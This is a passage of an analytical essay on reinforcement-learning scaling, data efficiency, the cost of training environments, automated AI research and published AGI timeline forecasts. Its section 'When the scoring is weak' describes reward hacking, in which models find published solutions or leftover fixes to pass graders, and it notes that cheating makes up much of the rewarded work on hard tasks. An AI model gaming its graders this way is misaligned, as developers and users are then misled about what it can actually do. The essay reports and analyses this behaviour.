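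Patel also cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months as evidence that data matters more than algorithms. He argues that competitors can copy data by distilling a model's public answers, but can't copy its training tricks that way. The short lag is suggestive, but it doesn't show that data matters more, because training methods also spread when researchers publish them or change employers.

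### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the human brain has far more connections than any current model has parameters. Patel argues that size still can't close the gap. He relies on a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's error in predicting new text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

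Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split of a fixed budget, a small percentage increase in parameters, paid for by the same percentage cut in tokens, leaves the error unchanged. This requires

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter term is therefore b/a, or 0.82, times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. If N grows without limit, the parameter term disappears. To keep the same error, the model can then use a smaller amount of data D′, where

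B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large model would therefore need about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. A model that now trains on 36 trillion tokens would still need about 4.2 trillion, or 21,000 times a person's 200 million words. Somewhat different exponents wouldn't change the conclusion. The data needed would fall about sevenfold if both exponents were 0.35, and a thousandfold only if both were as low as 0.1.

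The data saved by unlimited model size depends more on the starting model than Patel suggests. The 8.5-fold saving applies only to a model with the best split for its training budget, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train smaller models on more text because small models cost less to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, say developers use up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Suppose a developer uses ten times the tokens and a tenth of the parameters of the best split. The parameter term is then 3.4 times the data term, and the saving from unlimited size is (1 + 3.4)^3.57, or about 200-fold. Some of the apparent inefficiency of small models therefore comes from a deliberate choice to reduce running costs. This explains less about the largest models, which Patel puts at about 5 trillion parameters, because training them on 100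 trillion tokens would match the best split of 20 tokens per parameter.

### What the formula leaves out

The law treats every token as new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the law can't distinguish a trillion fresh tokens from repeated passes over a smaller set. It therefore can't represent someone who reads little but thinks a great deal about what they read.

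Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person. With the standard training recipe, adding passes over the text and parameters eventually made the model worse, because it memorised the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Without a better recipe, an unlimited number of parameters (N) would therefore not achieve even the 8.5-fold saving.

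Greatly strengthening weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, made the error fall steadily with model size, with an exponent of 1.02 instead of Chinchilla's 0.34. A steeper exponent brings the error close to its floor at a smaller model size, but it doesn't lower the floor, which depends on the data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, called an ensemble, did lower it. With both changes, the error fell to a level that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach.

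In a test closer to mid-training, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat a model trained the usual way on 73 billion. These are large savings for simple changes, but the experiments used small models, and the gap with people is a factor of tens of thousands. Later work, such as *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), also gets steady improvement from ensembles. The independent writer Gwern proposes that enormous models trained very aggressively on small, varied datasets might generalise as people do. If he is right, Patel's formula describes the wrong kind of training, but nobody has yet demonstrated this.

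Another objection, from readers of Patel's essay, is that the formula measures next-token prediction, at which people are much worse than language models, even after reading 200 million words. The calculation therefore doesn't compare how much data each needs to reach the same ability. A modest drop in prediction error might also make a model learn new tasks much faster.

### What people bring with them

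The main objection to Patel's comparison is that people never start from nothing. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised familiar features, such as ladders and spikes, in a simple video game. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised version.

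People might inherit some of this knowledge, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but 3 billion base pairs at two bits each come to only 750 megabytes, which strengthens his point. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning rule and useful drives such as curiosity, which take little space to specify. Patel accepts this but thinks the equivalent of training the parameters happens within a lifetime.

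People also receive much more than words. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings in guinea pigs, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, it would send 2 × 10¹⁵ bits over 200 million waking seconds, roughly the first 12 years of life. Forty trillion tokens, at Ord's 3 bits each, contain 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this count the child has received about 17 times as much data as the model.

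The intelligence of blind and deaf people is strong evidence against relying on that count of sensory data. Patel notes that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who use sign language and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million words. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, adds that vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data. If the volume of data explained human intelligence, blindness should do it enormous damage. But blind people still learn by touching and moving things, so their abilities don't show that text alone would be enough. Byrnes also points out that a count that includes a child's vision should include the images that models train on.

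A third explanation is that people get more from each experience by replaying it and imagining alternatives. Some game-playing systems do something similar. EfficientZero V2, for example, learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It failed badly on some games that require long exploration, scoring about 100 on Private Eye against roughly 70,000 for a person.

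Byrnes doubts that this makes the comparison with people any closer. Mental practice uses up a person's limited hours, since someone replaying a chess game in their head isn't taking in anything new at the time. But a computer can run millions of imagined games alongside a few real ones. The method could still be valuable to a developer who has little data but plenty of computation.

These explanations all apply to driving. Patel says a teenager needs 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have used, even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience. Sixteen years is about 90,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software, which at 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours, or nearly 4,000 times as much. Waymo's 200 million miles, at 20 miles an hour, are only about 110 times as much. However, miles driven are a rough guide to training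 data, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

The computer in the car is also small. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, but if it's about one, the car's network is thousands of times smaller than the brain. Byrnes replies that size isn't the whole problem. Nobody has a general algorithm that could train on videos, books and virtual worlds for the equivalent of 18 years and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, someone would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. Nobody has tried the experiment with a very large model, so size and known methods might still be enough.

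### Learning within a prompt

A trained model can pick up a new notation or the conventions of an unfamiliar program from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Critics of Patel's comparison argue that this is the fairer match for how an educated adult learns something new.

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with 32 people on the same simple video games, in which players saw coloured objects on a grid and had to discover the rules. The models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time, while two systems that learned each game from scratch by RL needed orders of magnitude more. The models' prompt included general hints about such games, which may have helped. People were better at using what they had discovered. Their typical repeat win took 32 moves, against 45 to 88 for the models. Some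 models copied their first winning route even after describing a shorter one.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that includes the strongest 2026 models. It uses 20 newly written text games with unfamiliar rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each player had five or ten attempts at a game, and between 21 and 30 students tried each game.

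| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

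The best agents beat the average of the top five students on all three measures, so they probably learned these games from fewer attempts than a typical student would need. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top student beat every agent on best score, but they picked the highest scorer separately for each game, while an agent's result averages several trials.

The agents improved more slowly when Li and colleagues kept a game's rules but changed its characters or layout between attempts. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 to 2.2 points per attempt, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Some agents remembered which menu position had worked and chose it again after the menu had changed. The students varied their strategies more than the agents did and recovered from a bad attempt more often.

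These results make the million-fold figure a poor guide to how a finished model learns, but they don't account for the hundreds of experts. A profession has thousands of conventions and often no score, unlike a short game with a few rules and a score at the end. The agents also kept what they learned only in their notes and transcripts, which Li and colleagues cleared before each new trial, whereas someone in a new job accumulates skill for years.

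Pre-training can also reduce the practice that RL needs. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) describes using RL to train a pre-trained model of 4 billion parameters to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The model trained on 160 games, compared with 256,000 for agents that learned from scratch, and averaged 12.3 points out of 25 in one version of the test. The agents had 1,600 times as much practice as the model, but the two didn't necessarily reach the same standard.

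### What an environment costs

Developers buy environments and tasks to teach skills that a model can't learn from a prompt. Around the start of 2026, Chris Barber and JS Denain gathered information for Epoch AI from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. The table combines their figures with three from other sources.

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
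| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | usually $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| Computation used on one task over its life | about $2,400 |
| An hour of a lawyer's time | $400 |

The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of such copies. A developer buys each copy once and can reuse it for later models. Recruiters were advertising the lawyer's rate in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

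The computation figure comes from Erdil and colleagues, who assume rollouts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. At that price, 64 rollouts cost $480 and five runs cost $2,400. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 16 rollouts per question, five runs would cost $600. xAI charged customers the same price per token for Grok 4, so a developer's own cost would be lower, though Erdil and colleagues argue that the developer could have sold the same computation at that price.

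They conclude that developers who spend thousands of dollars on computation for a task shouldn't try to save money on the task itself. The arithmetic supports this, but their company, Mechanize, sells environments. In August 2025 they predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. A few months later, Barber and Denain heard a range of prices that was mostly below that.

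Total spending on environments is large but much smaller than spending on computation. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computation in 2026. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

### Who builds them, and what they can score

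Specialist start-ups, AI developers' own staff, software companies and firms that once mainly supplied human-labelled data all build training environments. Mercor, one such data firm, works with tens of thousands of experts, from doctors to wine specialists (Gold, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, 2026). In July it bought Deeptune, which builds environments (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). By November, investors valued Mercor at $20 billion (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026).

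Mercor's accounts give a rough idea of how much human work is involved. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. About 91% came from developers of general-purpose models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If contractors averaged $100 an hour, they would have worked about 4 million hours, equivalent to some 4,000 people working full-time for those six months. On this estimate, one of the largest suppliers uses no more expert labour than a big hospital does, though Patel is right that models need a great deal of it.

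The people Barber and Denain interviewed said it is harder to manage experts and check their work than to find them. Those checks include whether contractors are having a language model write the tasks. Tasks must also be neither too easy nor impossible. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, so that GRPO gets a training signal.

Mathematics tasks are the easiest to supply, since they may need only a question and an answer key. Coding tasks are nearly as easy, but a clumsy program can pass the same unit tests as a well-designed one. One of the fastest-growing areas is routine office work, such as filing an expense report or building a spreadsheet table, where a program can compare the result with the correct one. These tasks often run on copies of commercial software, and one researcher complained that many copies are too buggy to be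 useful.

Medical advice and legal drafting need human judgement. Gold describes how Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who taught at Stanford, grades a model's answers against criteria that she and other doctors wrote. Experts in law and finance are also developing such criteria. The score depends on what the experts thought to include. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) offers a way to use less of their time. Its algorithm selects which pairs of answers people compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a standard method that used 200,000.

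### When the scoring is weak

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. For example, a model asked to fix a program may search the internet for the published solution, or find the fix in a later version of the code that the environment's builder forgot to remove. Builders needed many rounds of testing to close these loopholes, even though models had become less prone to exploiting them over the previous year.

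Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to cheating. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 2% of rollouts and cheats successfully in another 1%. The verifier rewards both, so a third of the rewarded rollouts are cheats. If the task is beyond the model's ability, all of them are. A developer who moves to harder tasks to extend a model's abilities therefore also needs better verifiers.

Weak scoring also makes data look cheaper than it is. If tasks cost $200 each and half are exploitable, each sound task costs $400 plus the computation wasted on an exploitable one. Erdil and colleagues estimate that computation at $2,400 per task, far more than the tasks themselves cost.

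### When inefficient training pays

Patel concedes that inefficiency may not matter commercially. A person who had to read every public program before writing one would be unemployable, but a developer can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Copies of the model can also work on many projects at once.

At the prices above, a $2,000 task with $2,400 of computation costs $4,400 in total. The table gives rough estimates of how often customers would have to use a skill to recover the cost of training, with savings measured after the cost of running the model.

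| Tasks needed for the skill | Training cost | Uses needed if each saves $400 | Uses needed if each saves $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4.4 million | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | $440 million | 1.1 million | 110 million |
| 1 million | $4.4 billion | 11 million | 1.1 billion |

Nobody has published how many tasks a profession requires, and the number probably varies enormously. But even the last row is possible for programming or customer service, so Patel's concession holds for common work. A developer also has to repeat some of the spending with each new model. Retraining on a million tasks at $480 of computation each would cost $480 million, even if the developer already owned the tasks.

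The cost of training is much harder to recover for rare work. If a company carries out its own procedure 500 times a year and a trained model saves $400 each time, even the cheapest training in the table would take 22 years to pay for itself. For work like this, a model has to learn from documents and corrections on the job, as a new employee does. Transfer from more common tasks would reduce the cost, but experiments on small agents suggest it can't be relied on.

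Much professional work combines common skills with problems nobody could have prepared for. Patel puts software engineering in this group and says he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Replying to a reader who thought he was too concerned with human-like learning, he agreed that developers should keep scaling methods that work. He added that systems which also learned as efficiently as people would be far more powerful, because they could share what they learned and train on much more than any person could. Developers hope automated AI researchers will find a way for systems to learn this efficiently, a plan Patel leaves for a later essay.

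## How do these limits affect forecasts of AGI?

A poor return on RL compute delays AGI only if developers can't get the missing improvement some other way. Written out in full, the argument for a delay has six steps:

1. An improvement as large as a jump between GPT models takes about a million times more RL compute.
2. RL already uses so much of the training budget that developers can't expand it much further without expanding the whole budget.
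3. The whole budget can't grow a million-fold soon.
4. Better algorithms won't make RL compute go much further.
5. Larger base models and longer reasoning won't supply the improvement instead.
6. AGI requires at least one more improvement of this size, including on work that developers haven't trained models to do.

Ord has argued for the first three steps in detail, although the figure in step 1 could plausibly be as low as 1,000. The last three steps matter just as much, but the evidence for them is weaker. Nobody knows how many GPT-sized jumps separate today's models from AGI. If the gains from RL stay narrow, a shortage of good environments may also limit developers before a shortage of compute does.

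### How long a million-fold increase takes

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how fast the inputs to AI are growing. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a given capability requires, has roughly tripled each year. The time needed for any increase is

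years = ln(increase needed) / ln(growth per year)

If compute grows fivefold a year, a million-fold increase takes 13.8/1.61, or about 8.6 years. If efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the same increase takes about 5.1 years. The table illustrates how much the answer depends on the inputs, and its entries are not forecasts of AGI.

| RL increase needed | Compute grows 3.3× a year | Compute grows 5× | Compute 5×, efficiency 3× | Compute 5×, efficiency 10× |
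|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 years | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 32,000 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The 3.3-fold rate is an estimate of how fast the total supply of AI chips is growing, and training compute can't grow faster than that supply forever. The efficiency figures are less certain. The threefold estimate is for pre-training, while estimates for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe scaling laws for RL as "largely unpublished", so nobody outside the large developers knows how quickly RL itself is becoming more efficient.

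Compute growth may also slow. If compute grows fivefold a year for three years and then doubles each year, a million-fold increase takes 16 years without efficiency gains and about 6 with them.

Some algorithmic improvements would shorten the wait much more than others. If RL compute grows fivefold a year, an improvement that cuts the compute needed for any level of performance to a third saves about eight months, once. Doubling the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute halves the number of tenfold increases needed, so the million-fold requirement becomes a thousand-fold one and the wait falls from 8.6 years to 4.3. Step 4 therefore depends mainly on whether researchers can make the RL curve steeper.

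### When everything else grows too

These waiting times assume that all the improvement comes from RL. Under Ord's exchange rates, a GPT-sized jump takes two tenfold increases in pre-training, three in inference or six in RL, so one tenfold increase provides 1/2, 1/3 or 1/6 of a jump. If the gains are additive, a developer gets the most improvement by dividing its budget between pre-training, inference and RL in the same proportions, 3:2:1. Ord suggests this split in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), though he expects the pre-training share to decline as high-quality text runs out.

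| What grows fivefold a year | Jumps per tenfold increase | Years per jump |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | 1/6 | 8.6 |
| Pre-training only | 1/2 | 2.9 |
| RL and inference | 1/2 | 2.9 |
| Pre-training, RL and inference | 1 | 1.4 |

By Ord's numbers, a developer who could scale up pre-training, inference and RL together would get a jump as large as the one between GPT generations every year and a half, and RL would contribute only a sixth of it. Poor returns to RL would therefore delay AGI for long only if pre-training and inference had also stopped producing gains.

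Ord argues that adding more chips to pre-training is already producing fewer practical gains, whether or not the official scaling laws continue to hold. Longer reasoning has its own limit, because fivefold annual growth in tokens per answer also makes each answer cost five times as much every year. The price declines that Epoch AI measured would roughly offset this, although shorter reasoning accounted for part of them.

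The table could also be too pessimistic, because the gains from pre-training and RL may reinforce each other. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pre-training gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. In that case, a larger base model would both raise the starting point of the RL curve and make it steeper.

### What forecasters think is missing

In the February discussion, Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still increase RL compute tenfold before it matched the usual pre-training compute, and then tenfold again, because OpenAI had already used ten times the usual amount to pre-train GPT-4.5. If each tenfold increase gives 1/6 of a GPT-sized jump, the two together would give a third of one. After that, he expects compute scaling to contribute roughly half as much to progress as it has since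 2020. He allows that a new kind of scaling might arrive in time, as RL did when pre-training slowed.

In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord adds that compute grew quickly in the early years partly because companies spent more and moved existing chip production over to AI, neither of which can continue indefinitely. He also stresses that the largest recent gains came on tasks where a program can check the answer, whereas an AI learning to run a café by trial and error might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

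Dwarkesh Patel and two researchers he interviewed put more weight on models' inability to learn as people do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models can't go on learning from their work as an employee does. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, told Patel a month later that models generalise much worse than people. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by Ord, gives Patel's own median as 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role.

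For these three, the date of AGI depends less on how fast compute grows than on when somebody finds a better learning method. That could happen next year or take decades, so the arithmetic above is little help in estimating their dates. The 2026 agents' strong scores on unfamiliar text games weaken this argument, but only for skills that an agent can learn in a few attempts and keep in its notes.

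Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects RL to generalise once it covers enough tasks. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) recounts an interview in which Patel pressed him on this and Amodei repeatedly compared RL with pre-training in the days of GPT-2. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text could do little beyond it, whereas GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, began to handle tasks that nobody had targeted. If RL follows the same path, it transfers narrowly today because it is trained on too few environments, and step 6 fails.

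Reed finds Amodei's analogy weak and says that, if broad RL did generalise, he would have expected AI companies to show it by now. The lack of a public demonstration isn't strong evidence against Amodei, because the companies keep their training tasks private. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing his analogy.

Others expect size to be enough. On this view, AGI depends on the cost of larger training runs, and RL is a finishing stage. Gwern proposes that enormous models might learn from small datasets as people do, and Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to overtake a smaller one. The main argument against this view is Patel's calculation from the Chinchilla law, if that law applies to the methods Gwern has in mind.

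### Can automated research remove the limits?

Developers hope that AI systems will find better algorithms themselves. AI research suits RL unusually well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect most, and possibly all, of this research to be automated within a few years. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The group includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

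The companies' own measurements show AI quickly taking on more of their work. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, and that the share of its research and development work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

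Other evidence is less encouraging. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Both sets of results could be accurate, because staff can hand over a growing share of their work as the tools become more convenient and reliable, even if the tools still can't do the hardest parts. The share of work an AI system does is also a poor measure of how much faster the research goes, since the remaining human work may limit the overall speed.

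### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out when AI research would speed itself up without more chips or people. Their condition for this is

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

Each term is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and set the third term at 6.5, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 points to the index. The middle term must then be greater than 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each extra point must make AI research about 15% more productive.

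They estimate from the speed-ups that AI engineers report that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback would therefore add to progress but not sustain an acceleration by itself, though they see signs that the figure is rising.

Both numbers are uncertain. At about 15 index points a year, a 9% gain per point would compound to a 3.6-fold gain in productivity each year. Anthropic staff reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, but METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. If productivity doubled over a year, the gain per point would be under 5%.

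The estimated threshold can vary just as much. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If these are comparable with the figure Cunningham and colleagues use, the threshold falls to between 8% and 13%, so the reported 9% may already meet it. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is lower and the threshold rises to 23%. Nobody outside the companies has the spending figures needed to settle this.

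Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. That would make most of the waiting times in the earlier table irrelevant.

### Experiments and waiting time

A large automated workforce would still need chips to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest going on experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

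RL research may be especially affected by this problem because, as Khatri and colleagues found, short runs can favour the wrong recipe. Comparing recipes for agents that work for days would require longer rollouts than their mathematics problems did, and probably much more compute. Better extrapolation from small runs would help, and AI systems might find a way to do it.

Time is a separate limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to help produce the next and put it to work. If each generation took three months, and successive generations multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, capability would be 1,024 times higher after a year but still finite. Some economic models imply that capability becomes infinite on a particular date, but this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. For example,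 if generations took 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75 and so on, infinitely many would fit within six months.

This rules out the most extreme kind of growth as long as each generation takes a fixed time. Automated research could still be fast, as the thousand-fold example shows. Training runs can take three months or more, but developers can also improve an existing model with further RL, which shortens the cycle.

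### Progress in research without progress elsewhere

Automated research could succeed and still leave AGI some way off. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are needed for the feedback. In their model, broad capabilities accelerate only if

strength of the research feedback + change in how much broad skills benefit > 1

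Suppose the research feedback has a strength of 1.2, so research accelerates. If every 1% improvement in algorithms also reduces the responsiveness of broad skills by 0.3%, the total is 0.9, and progress in broad skills doesn't accelerate. This could happen if better algorithms helped mainly with tasks that a program can check, while other work ran short of data.

Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that AI companies have nothing for them to practise on in most kinds of work. The internet contains programmers' code, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner wouldn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulations wouldn't help either, because they can't supply the preferences of customers and rivals who haven't yet reacted to anything.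 An isolated group of AI researchers would therefore improve test scores without knowing whether the skill was real. As an example of misleading scores, Reed says that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

This is a good reason to doubt that a data centre could produce an expert negotiator or chief executive unaided, but a less convincing reason to doubt that it could find a better learning algorithm. Reed says that automated researchers couldn't recognise such an algorithm without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. But they could compare algorithms on thousands of invented games, old datasets and unfamiliar programs, and one that learned all of these from fewer attempts would probably be better at learning a job too. Reed also treats deployment as slow and painful, although businesses already use these models widely.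 It is less clear whether customers will let developers train on the results.

Ord has come to a similar view from a different argument. He tells Wiblin that a newly trained superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate, better than any other applicant for a junior post but lacking experience, relationships and trust. Reaching senior level could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Whether this delays AGI depends on the definition, because a system that can learn any job might count as AGI before it has learned most of them.

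### Comparing the published dates

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything | Most likely 2026–2027 | January 2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 | By March 2026 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Median 2032 | By March 2026 |
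| Metaculus forecasters | The site's "first general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world and double the pace of science | Median 2038 | July 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | By March 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

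The dates for Amodei, Kokotajlo, Patel and Erdil come from Forethought. Amodei added in February 2025 that such systems would almost certainly arrive by 2030. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from different definitions of AGI. Metaculus, a forecasting website, requires a general system to assemble a model car as well as pass a long conversation test and exams, so its forecast date depends partly on robotics. A separate question about "weakly general" AI has no robotics requirement and had a forecast date of August 2028. Ord uses a higher threshold than most definitions of AGI because he wants to know how long people have to prepare.

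The Forecasting Research Institute's figure is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median date if that happens is 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. Under the same condition, the median date for the institute's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

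A single date also leaves out the wide uncertainty in a forecast. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050, and Ord's runs from about 3 years away to 100. Ord concludes that people should plan for the whole range, and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five.

None of these forecasts has a separate parameter for RL efficiency. AI Futures, a forecasting group, extrapolates from METR's time horizons, and in April 2026 estimated that these double every 4 to 4.5 months. Slower returns from RL would therefore affect its forecast dates through that trend. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. If a slowdown doubled the doubling time, the same increase would take 56 months.

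Metaculus and the institute collect judgements, so RL affects their forecasts only as far as each forecaster has considered it. Ord clearly has, but he doesn't calculate his median of 2038 from his scaling estimates. He also gives other reasons, including that AGI may need new ideas and that more layers of ability may lie beyond the current benchmarks. Even if RL were shown to scale twice as well as he thinks, we couldn't calculate how many years his median should move.

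### The record so far

Forecasts in broad surveys have tended to move earlier. In a survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, the expected wait for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

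Some of the earliest dates have moved later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he and others began writing *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid automation of AI research, but he had moved it later by the time they published in April 2025. One of the team wrote in *Comments on AI 2027* that changing the scenario's date would have taken a lot of work and that 2027 still seemed about as justified as 2028. The same person sympathised with the worry that the group would lose credibility if superhuman coders didn't appear by 2027. The period Amodei considers most likely runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

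The ECI, the best single series for checking whether progress has slowed, shows no sign of a slowdown through September 2026. The leading score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with roughly 8 before the spring of 2024.

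This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Ord's October 2025 essay, which suggested that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. It is also weak evidence against the small slowdown he expected in 2026, but it can't refute his main prediction, which covers 2027 onwards.

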